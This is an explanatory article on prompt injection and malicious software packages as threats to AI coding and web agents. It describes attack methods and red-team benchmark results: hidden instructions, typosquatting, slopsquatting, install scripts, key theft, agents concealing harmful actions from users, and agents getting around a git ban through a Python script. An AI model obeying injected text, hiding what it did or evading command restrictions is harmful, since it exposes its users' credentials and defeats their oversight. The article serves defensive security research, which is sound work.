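# Prompt injection and malicious software packages as threats to autonomous AI agents

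## How agents come to read strangers' text and run strangers' code

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, with little human review of each step. To do useful work, an agent has to take in text and code from people its owner has never met. The text includes web pages, emails, documentation and bug reports, and the code mostly comes in packages, the ready-made components from which programmers assemble software.

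Attackers can exploit both the text an agent reads and the code it runs. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. A malicious package is a software package that contains harmful code. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, lists prompt injection and malware among the risks of letting the agent go online. The two should behave differently, since injected text has to influence the model's behavior while code only has to run, but both reach an agent through the same few steps of its work.

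### The agent loop

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex. The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

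A model's context is the text it works from at any moment. The parts of the prompt are labeled, and in Codex the labels give system and developer instructions more weight than the user's. But whatever a tool returns, including a stranger's web page, is added to the same text as the user's request, and the model chooses its next action based on all of it.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of another coding agent, calls the software around the model an "agentic harness". The harness supplies the tools, manages the context and determines which actions need a person's approval. Claude Code can run any command that its user could run, including package managers, which download and install packages. In manual mode, the harness asks the user before each file edit or shell command. In automatic mode, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones,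 without asking the user. Recent versions start in automatic mode by default when a person works with the agent in a terminal.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes approval from a second control, the sandbox. This is an isolated environment that limits what a command can technically do, such as which files it can write or whether it can reach the network. In Codex, Bolin notes, the sandbox applies to the built-in command line, but tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own restrictions.

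Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) argue in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* that requiring a person to approve every action would remove what makes agents useful. An agent saves time because it can compile a program, read the error, look up missing information, install what it lacks and try again without asking. They also expect that most developers would eventually click "allow all" if asked constantly. An agent that runs directly on someone's laptop has that person's access rights, so it can reach the passwords and keys stored there.

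*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) contrasts agents with plain chatbots. A chatbot that takes one input and gives one output needs a filter at each end. An agent keeps information from one step to the next, makes plans and changes its surroundings, so a series of actions can cause harm even if the agent's owner permitted each one.

### One task from start to finish

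*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) studies a very ordinary programming task, in which a developer has copied a project from a public code-hosting site and tells a coding agent to set it up.

The agent first reads the README, which introduces the project and explains how to install it, and a file that lists the packages the project needs. The project's owners wrote most of this text, but in an open project anyone can propose a change, and Bagmar and Saraf point out that changes to documentation alone often go through without close review. Outside text can therefore reach the agent before it has done anything else.

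The agent then works out an installation command from what it has read and runs it. The package manager fetches strangers' code, and there can be a lot of it. *BootstrapAgent* (2026), a paper on how agents set up code repositories, has the agent assume a bare machine with no language runtime, compiler, package manager or test tools, and install each of them before first use.

Something usually fails, and the agent reads the error message. It may also search the web, open a public bug report (an "issue") about the same error, or read the README of a package it has just installed. OpenAI lists web pages, issues and the READMEs of dependencies as places where an injection can appear. The error message may come from a stranger's program, and one attack that Bagmar and Saraf consider is a misleading error that recommends the wrong package. After reading these sources, the agent may install something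 else. Finally, it checks its work by running the project's tests or loading its main module, which executes some of the code it has installed.

Reading and installing are hard to separate in practice because what an agent reads determines what it installs. OpenAI partly separates them in the cloud version of Codex. A setup phase with network access installs the dependencies, and the agent then works offline unless the user allows network access. This keeps the open web out of the agent's context by default, but the agent is still exposed to the project's own files and the packages installed during setup.

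Bagmar and Saraf describe this as a chain of delegation. The developer relies on the agent, the agent relies on the documentation, and the package manager relies on whichever registry it is given. No step in the chain checks a package's name, source and version against what the developer meant to install. A person typing the command might pause at a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address.

### Prompt injection

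Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text and instead followed a contrary instruction inside it. In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed calling this prompt injection, after SQL injection, an attack on databases. A program is open to SQL injection when it builds a database query by joining a visitor's input to its own text, because the visitor can then type query language that changes what the database does. Programmers prevent this by passing the query and the input separately. Willison wanted a similar separation for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture they had then.

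In those first examples, the person supplying the input was also the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) considered attacks in which the user is innocent and a third party supplies the instructions. In this indirect prompt injection, the attacker never touches the victim's software but leaves instructions where it is likely to retrieve them, such as on a public page that a search will turn up, in an email that an assistant will process, or in code in a public repository. The text can be invisible to a person looking at the same page. Agents mostly face this indirect form. Google distinguishes it from a jailbreak, in which users themselves try to get a chatbot around its rules.

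Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that includes a request to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user has only asked for a summary of the document, the agent would be wrong to act on the request. But if the user has told the agent to do whatever the document asks, the agent should send the report. The sender can also matter, since a request for confidential papers may be routine from a colleague but an attack from an outsider.

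Project setup is hard to classify by this test. The developer has asked the agent to act on the README, so its installation instructions fall within the request, but an instruction to send the developer's keys to an unknown server clearly does not. A README that names the wrong package falls somewhere in between. Bagmar and Saraf classify it as an attack on package installation, distinct from injections that target the model's reasoning. That seems sensible, since the agent is doing what its user asked and the harm comes from the code it fetches.

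### Packages, registries and install scripts

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Developers publish packages in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and anyone can install them with a package manager. Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can register a package on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

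A program's dependencies are the packages it needs. These usually have dependencies of their own, so a developer who asks for one package receives a tree of them and may never have heard of most. In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) describe package managers fetching dozens or hundreds of dependencies for a single project. They argue that nobody can rigorously review that much code, so users have to trust the wider community to notice an attack in time. A supply-chain attack exploits this trust by reaching victims through software or services they already rely on.

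Some packages contain install scripts, code that the package manager may run during installation, before anyone has used the package. npm's documentation describes one legitimate use, which is compiling code for the particular machine. But an install script can in principle do anything the person installing the package could do.

Until this year, npm ran such scripts automatically for every dependency, including indirect ones. GitHub announced the end of this default in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The new version, released in July, skips a dependency's install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them, and by default it does not fetch dependencies from arbitrary web addresses outside the registry. Python's usual installer, pip, can still run a package's own setup code during installation, according to Bagmar and Saraf.

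Blocking install scripts only stops a package from running code during installation. The package's ordinary code still runs when a program loads it, and an agent that has just set up a project will often load it within minutes to see whether the setup worked.

### How a bad package arrives

The oldest trick is typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name one or two characters away from that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype it. Bagmar and Saraf give particular attention to names that differ only in a separator, such as a missing hyphen, because the false name is then a plausible spelling of the real one.

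In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider publishes a package in a public registry under the same name as one that a company keeps in a private registry for internal use. A package manager that searches both registries may pick the public package, even when the name is spelled correctly. Churilov traces the technique to a 2021 disclosure by the researcher Birsan.

Language models are another source of wrong names, because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) calls this package hallucination, and also applies the term to names that are wrong for the programming language in question. An attacker can register an invented name and expect that some later user, or some user's agent, will receive the same suggestion and install the attacker's package. This is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports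 in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

All of these attacks depend on someone requesting the wrong package or a package manager searching the wrong registry. When an attacker takes over a genuine package, the name and registry are both correct, and earlier versions may have been harmless for years. Vyskočil and colleagues single out the case in which a trustworthy package turns malicious in a minor update.

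To take over a package, attackers often try to steal credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to an account or service. The most direct route is a publishing token, which lets its holder release new versions of a package. Attackers also target the build pipeline (CI/CD), the automated system that tests, builds and releases software, because it often holds credentials of its own. npm is also restricting publishing tokens. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), tokens that skip two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish directly from around January 2027, and a person will have to approve each release made with them.

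### Four kinds of consequence

*Wasted computation* means tokens (the units of text by which providers measure a model's work), processor time or money spent on something that does not serve the user. Google describes a website that tries to lure AI readers to a second page, which sends them endless text. An agent that opens that page keeps reading at its owner's expense.

*Arbitrary code execution* means that attackers can run code of their choice on the victim's machine. For example, an agent might install a look-alike package whose install script starts a program that gives the attacker remote control. Greshake and colleagues compare a model's processing of injected text to arbitrary code execution, since the text can redirect what the model does. The comparison is useful, but in the usual computer security sense, an injection achieves code execution only if the agent has a tool that runs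 programs and the attacker gets the agent to use it.

*Exposed credentials* are passwords, keys or tokens that an attacker could have obtained. For example, a coding agent might read a web page with hidden instructions and send a stranger the key to its owner's cloud account. This harms the owner even before anyone misuses the key, because the owner has to assume that someone will and replace it.

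*Downstream damage* is harm to people or systems beyond the agent and machine first attacked. If the victim maintains a popular package, an attacker who obtains the publishing token can put malicious code in the next release, which reaches everyone who updates. Greshake and colleagues describe how injected text could also spread like a computer worm, with an email assistant that reads and sends messages passing the injection on to other people's assistants.

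A single attack can cause several of these harms. A malicious install script already runs the attacker's code. If it copies a publishing token, it has also exposed a credential, and once the attacker releases something with that token, the damage spreads to downstream users. Only wasted computation requires no such access, because an attacker can run up somebody's bill without controlling the machine or learning a password.

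## What the design of models and package managers implies

Part of the comparison between injected text and malicious packages can be inferred from how the software works, without experiments. Malicious code only has to run, while injected text has to influence a model, which may act on the text in one run and not in another.

### Instructions and data in one stream

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) represents the text an agent's model receives as *z* = concat(*I*, *O*), which joins the trusted instructions *I* end to end with untrusted material *O*, such as web pages and tool output. The model computes each next token from the whole of *z*. A harness can label part of the text as untrusted, but the labels are just more tokens, and nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the untrusted part to have zero influence on the output.

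Databases do have such a boundary. David C explained the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. When a program passes the query and the visitor's input separately, the database engine can never interpret the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to prefer real instructions, or mark which text is data. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it, and concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

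In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) still defends his choice of the name "prompt injection" because SQL injection "has the same underlying problem" of mixing trusted and untrusted content. David C calls the comparison dangerous because security staff who know SQL injection may assume that prompt injection can be fixed as completely. They disagree much more about the analogy than about the mechanism. Willison also writes that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source, and that nobody knows how to prevent these attacks every time.

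If no boundary stops an injection, it succeeds with some probability. Alpay and Alpay define security by comparing two runs of an agent on the same task, one with an attacker's text and one with harmless text that reveals the same permitted information. The agent is secure to within a small number ε if no efficient attacker can change the probability of a forbidden outcome by more than ε.

They also split the risk into parts. Let *q* be the probability that a defense leaves the attacker's instruction in the text the model sees, *a* the probability of a forbidden output when the instruction is there, and *b* the probability when it is gone. Then:

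risk = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that a filter misses one injection in ten, that the model obeys one in five of those that reach it, and that it never produces the forbidden action unprompted. The risk is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If a separate check on the model's proposed actions misses one bad action in ten, the risk that a bad action is carried out falls to 0.2%. A warning label removes nothing from the text, so *q* stays at 1 and the risk depends only on how often the model obeys. Alpay and Alpay call this the difference between annotating a boundary and enforcing one.

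Even a low success rate matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a wording that fails once will probably fail again on the same model, but attackers can keep changing the wording. This is why Willison distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

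### The confused deputy

Security engineers called a related problem the "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

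The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would then have to supply a capability for the output file, so someone who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct output there.

An agent that reads a stranger's web page is in much the same position as the compiler. The agent has its user's access, which the stranger lacks, but the stranger's text can influence how the agent uses that access. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces all the identified attacks on agents' use of tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion".

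David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy could repair his compiler by changing how it received permissions, but David C argues that designers can only reduce the risk in a model. They should therefore judge an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the stranger should not have. Designs that separate outside data from control over tools extend this idea.

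Hardy also mentions a "companion problem", the Trojan horse. People who run a program lend it their authority, and a malicious program can abuse that authority. A malicious package fits this description well. It is built to do harm, unlike the compiler at Tymshare, which did harm only because someone misdirected it.

### Three conditions for data theft

An injection could steal data from an agent that has what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A coding agent often has all three, because it can read private files, open web pages and make network requests. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read private repositories and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could publish data through proposed code changes.

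The third condition is easy to overlook because an agent can leak data simply by putting it in the address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks. Willison says vendors have usually responded to reported attacks by blocking the specific route the data took, but they cannot do this for users who combine tools from different sources.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents the theft, and the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison discusses in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026), limits the outbound requests that ChatGPT can make. Fixed rules enforce these limits, so an attacker cannot lift them with a prompt. Injected text can still reach the model and distort its answer.

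The test only covers data theft. An agent can still waste its owner's money without having private data, or delete files without being able to send anything out. A malicious package can often meet all three conditions by itself. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, gives any package access to files and the network by default, so a package can read private data and send it away without involving the model.

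### Code runs without persuasion

The Node.js threat model, which sets out what the software does and does not defend against, treats all code Node.js is asked to run as trusted, including every dependency from npm. NodeSource's *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet* quotes the model's statement that this code "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". The Node.js project therefore does not count an attack by a malicious package as a flaw in Node.js, although its security guide ranks such packages among the most critical risks for its users.

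A model may refuse to write malware or to install a package it finds suspicious, but a refusal comes too late once the package's code is running. In their experiments, Bagmar and Saraf therefore count an agent as having failed if it warns the user only after installing a bad package.

Package managers differ in when they first run a stranger's code. *Install script allowlists* (2026) compares dozens of them:

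- Debian's package manager runs a package's install scripts with full administrator rights.
- Rust's Cargo runs dependencies' build scripts when it compiles a project, without a sandbox.
- Python's pip can install prebuilt packages, called wheels, which normally have no install scripts, but it may run a package's own code when it has to build from source.
- Swift's package manager and OCaml's opam run such code in a sandbox without network access.
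- Go compiles downloaded code but does not otherwise run it until someone runs or tests the program.

Python's developers have long known about their version of the problem. A request that pip not execute arbitrary code from the internet dates from 2012. A July 2026 security notice carried by Openwall (2026) still describes installing source packages from an untrusted index as "already an unsafe operation".

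npm's new default of blocking install scripts removes only one of these moments, or "the trigger, not the capability itself", as NodeSource's *npm v12 Blocks Install Scripts. So Why Aren't You Safe Yet?* puts it. The block also depends on who can lift it. GitHub explains that projects approve trusted scripts with an ordinary npm command. An agent that may run any command could run that one too, unless the harness prevents it.

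A malicious package can still fail if it targets another operating system or if the network blocks a connection it needs. These failures depend on the machine and the code, not on the model's judgment. The permissions of the process that runs the package also limit what it can do, which is why a sandbox can contain it.

### Three agents compared

The damage each threat can do depends on the agent's tools and on what its machine can reach. The table below compares three designs. The web researcher searches for pages, reads them and writes an answer. It has no command line, and its tools cannot reach any secrets. The coding agent runs on a developer's laptop under the developer's account, with no sandbox. The pipeline agent reads proposed changes, runs commands to build and test a package, and works in a job that also holds a publishing token. The entries show what each design permits but do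 not estimate how often it happens.

| Agent and threat | Wasted computation | Arbitrary code execution | Exposed credentials | Downstream damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher: injected text | Yes, until a spending or time limit stops it | No, because no tool runs code | None through its tools | A false answer can mislead people who rely on it |
| Web researcher: malicious package | Only if the harness itself uses the package | Same condition, on the harness's machine | Any key the harness holds, such as the one for the model provider | Whatever that machine and those keys can reach |
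| Laptop coding agent: injected text | Yes | Yes, if the model issues a command and the harness allows it | Yes, if the model also reads a key and sends it out | Yes, through any account the agent can use |
| Laptop coding agent: malicious package | Yes, for example by mining cryptocurrency | Yes, once its code runs during installation, building or use | Any key the developer's account can read | Yes, through the same accounts, with no further choice by the model |
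| Pipeline agent: injected text | Yes, in tokens and build time | Yes, if the model issues a command and the pipeline allows it | The publishing token, if the model retrieves it and sends it out | A harmful release, if the model publishes one or leaks the token |
| Pipeline agent: malicious package | Yes, in build time | Yes, once the build or tests run its code | The publishing token | A harmful release to everyone who updates |

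The gap between the two threats is widest for the web researcher. Injected text can waste its time and spoil its answer, but the agent has no command line to misuse. If the user's question contains private information and the agent can open any address, a page could still try to extract that information. The agent's own software is a separate risk. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent needs a key to use a commercial model, and that the key should be hidden from the component that uses it. They cite a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package for connecting to models, as an attempt to steal such keys. An agent described as having no secrets may therefore hold a key in its harness.

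On the laptop, both threats can reach all four consequences. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off by default. When a user turns it on, commands can still read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access to them. Network access is more restricted because the list of allowed domains starts empty. With these default settings, the sandbox does more to stop a program from sending a stolen key off the machine than to stop it from reading the key.

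The damage a pipeline agent can cause downstream depends largely on what its publishing token allows. npm's older notice *Package install scripts vulnerability* describes how a malicious package, once installed, could add itself to the user's other packages and publish them. This can start without any human review, and Bagmar and Saraf note that a pipeline may also run changed dependencies before a person sees the change. If a token can only prepare a release for a person to approve, as npm plans for tokens that skip two-factor authentication, neither prompt injection nor a malicious package can use it to publish directly.

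### When the agent has a shell

The distinction between prompt injection and malicious packages seems to disappear once an agent can run commands. Injected text can lead the agent to install a package, which can then do everything a malicious package does. Willison raised this problem in August 2026, after none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded in a test of Claude Code that Anthropic commissioned. He imagined an agent reading documentation with instructions to fetch some files with a malicious helper program before running the tests. He could not see how any version of Claude Code's automatic approval would stop this attack. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* later reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had taken control of the agent through a web page.

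A package can also carry a prompt injection in its README or error messages. An incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent, involved both prompt injection and a malicious package.

When an agent has a shell and no sandbox, injected text can have the same consequences as a malicious package, and anyone deciding what an agent on a laptop may access should plan for that. But the two attacks produce those consequences in different ways.

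Attackers who inject text have to get it past the model, and sometimes also past a classifier or a person approving commands. Attackers who publish a look-alike package have to fool whoever chooses it, which may be the agent. If they take over a genuine package, they don't have to fool anyone on the victim's side. Node.js gives the example of a popular logging library whose new minor version sends passwords to an attacker. A project that accepts updates automatically would install it, and so would an agent following legitimate instructions.

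Against a single victim, a tampered update to a package that the project already uses should be more reliable than a prompt injection that leads to an installation. The injection works only if the model follows the text, the harness permits the command and the package's code then runs successfully. The update does not depend on the model's decision, but the attacker first has to take over the package, which may be much harder than posting a comment on a web page.

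The defenses also differ. Training a model to ignore injected instructions can prevent it from requesting a malicious package, but doesn't protect against a malicious version of a package the user wants. For that case, Node.js recommends a lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency, and a waiting period before installing new releases. It says most compromised packages are found and removed within hours, so waiting even one day avoids most of them. These measures are weaker against an injection that persuades the agent to add a new dependency, because the attacker may have published the package weeks earlier and npm lets a single command override the waiting period.

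Rules about which commands an agent may run are a poor substitute for isolation against either threat. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that got around a ban on the version-control program git by doing the same work from a Python script. An installation command also looks the same whether or not the package is malicious. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandbox limits the running process and any others it starts. Those limits apply whether injected text prompted the command or a routine update brought in the code. Restricting credentials also works against both threats. Willison advises giving coding agents only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key is worth little.

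## Experiments on agents that read injected text

Researchers measure how often models act on injected text by giving an agent an ordinary task, placing an attacker's text in something it will read, and checking what it does. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal. The rate depends on the rules of the test as well as the model, since researchers decide what attackers may know, how many tries they get and what counts as success.

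### Early benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that anyone can rerun on a new model. Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped later work on prompt injection. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, sorted attacks by the kind of harm they would cause. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, simulated a bank, a travel booking service, a Slack workspace, and an office with email and a calendar.

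*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes AgentDojo, which has more than 900 tests. Each test pairs a normal request, such as summarizing unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where a stranger's text normally would, for example in the body of an email. After the run, a program checks the simulated accounts for the result of the attack, such as a sent email or a money transfer, so an agent that only says it will obey does not count as compromised.

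InjecAgent and AgentDojo are now mostly of historical interest. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) criticize fixed benchmarks for containing outdated attacks on old models, and note that neither of these two covers coding agents or agents that operate a screen. But researchers can still use AgentDojo's simulated accounts to try new attacks.

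Hofer and colleagues tested attacks written by software. In their more successful method, a language model writes an injection and revises it based on the target's response. This worked in 45.2% of attempts on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and in about 5% on OpenAI's GPT-5. They also report that at least one of four attempts on GPT-5 succeeded in 30% of cases. Four attempts at 5% each could succeed in at most about 20% of cases, so the two figures must count success differently.

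### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan AI, a security company, had people write the attacks instead. It ran a three-week public competition with support from several AI laboratories and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

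The organizers wrote 41 scenarios. Each began partway through a conversation, after a user had asked for something ordinary and the agent had started work. The participant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email, a product review, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping, finance or home automation. Another 15 involved coding, and in the remaining 8 the agent worked from screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard (computer use).

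The harmful action was always closely related to the agent's task. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read, causing its user to miss the deadline. A coding agent asked to fix a bug might add a backdoor.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and then a language model checked whether the agent's final answer to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Dziemian and colleagues added the second check because users tend to read only the final answer. The full log of an agent's actions is usually available but too long for most people to inspect.

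The published rates exclude a pilot round and cover 37 of the scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in each of the 37 scenarios, but Opus 4.5 in only 13.

These figures are lower than the rates at which the agents took harmful actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also passed the concealment check. About a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed the check, which implies that it took the harmful action in around 2% of attempts. For many purposes the higher figures are the relevant ones, because an owner whose agent sends money to a stranger loses the money even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

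Averaged across models, attacks succeeded most often in the tool-use scenarios (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%), but rates varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 16.2% for computer use, nearly double its rate for tool use. Opus 4.5's rate was also highest for computer use, at 1.1%.

Despite this result, coding agents may not be inherently safer. The coding scenarios used conversations from real coding tools, while a language model simulated some of the tool output in other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the realistic conversations may have looked more like the examples developers use in safety training.

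### Why some models resist better

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have slightly lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31), but with so few models, a correlation this strong could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

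Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues think resistance depends more on how a developer trains its models than on the models' general ability. That seems plausible, but the competition could not test it directly because the developers differ in many ways besides safety training.

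The organizers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model, including two that had not been in the competition. Attacks transferred much more easily from resistant models to vulnerable ones than the other way round. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

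Hofer and colleagues found the same barrier with automated attacks. Injections they had tuned on small open models failed on GPT-5, so an attacker can't expect an injection developed on an open model to work on a leading one. This is only a modest obstacle when the leading model is publicly available, because attackers can buy access and tune their injections on it directly.

Old attacks also succeed less often on a developer's newer models. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may exist because participants wrote some of the attacks against the older model and none against the newer one.

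### Why the rates are an upper bound, and where they are not

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Participants could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew which action they had to make the agent take and which tools it had already used. An attacker who leaves a comment on a public web page normally knows none of this. To make an agent mark an email as read, for instance, the attacker might first have to discover the email's identifier.

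The organizers also asked providers to turn off the filters and classifiers that screen text for attacks, and ran most models without extended reasoning. Reasoning may help a little, since attacks in the transfer tests succeeded on Kimi K2 35% of the time without it and 30% with it.

However, the rates could be too low in some respects. The concealment check excluded many attacks that worked. Participants also had only one message to persuade the agent, whereas a real attacker might lead it through several pages or emails.

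Knowing the conversation may also help an attacker less than expected. Hofer and colleagues found that injections tuned across many tasks, which an attacker could write without knowing what the user would ask, worked as well as or better than injections tuned to one task. The agent's context already contains the names of its tools and the details of its accounts, so an attacker's text can rely on the model to fill these in.

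### Repeated attempts

Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may read thousands of outside texts a day, so even a success rate of 0.5% matters. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *p* = 0.5%, this comes to about 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000.

Only texts that carry an attack count as attempts. If an agent read 5,000 outside texts a day and one in a thousand contained an injection as good as those in the competition, it would meet 100 injections, and so reach the 39% figure, in 20 days. The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, and researchers have scanned the web to study how common injections are on real pages.

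The formula overstates the risk when some targets are much harder than others. For example, if attacks succeed 5% of the time in one of ten scenarios and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 0.5%. But an attacker who picks one scenario at random and makes 1,000 attempts has only a 10% chance of success, because no number of attempts will work in nine of the ten scenarios.

In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding and participants had spread their effort evenly, they should have beaten the model in about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. Uneven effort probably explains some of the difference, but some scenarios must also have been much harder than others.

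Published results for repeated attacks show the same thing. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which used especially strong attacks. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. The last column below gives the result the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

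| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

The prediction is close for ten attempts but much too high for a hundred or more. Even so, attackers who kept trying succeeded in most cases. Their success rate against Opus 4.6 with safeguards on was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

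An attacker can also improve the odds by reusing a text that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% average therefore combines many texts that hardly ever work with a few that work about half the time. An attacker who finds one of these few can put it on many pages. If the encounters were independent, an agent that met the text five times would have about a 97% chance of following it at least once.

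Participants in the competition often reused texts. One group of nearly identical texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A text that works on one person's agent will therefore probably work on many others that run the same model.

### Results for newer models

The models in the competition date from 2025. Developers have since reported much lower attack success rates, but they have also changed their tests, so it is hard to say exactly how large the improvement is.

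The attack's success against Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that it failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. The high rates in the table are for the same model operating a graphical interface. A developer who quoted only one of these results would give a very misleading impression of the model.

In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards against misuse. It reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), a business blog that summarized the system card, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time in coding tests, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

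Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is more critical. The researchers argue that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The two accounts may be compatible, because Anthropic's summary places Mythos 5 between Opus 4.8 and an earlier model, Mythos Preview, on its coding and computer-use safety tests. Mythos 5 could therefore be better than one predecessor and worse than the other.

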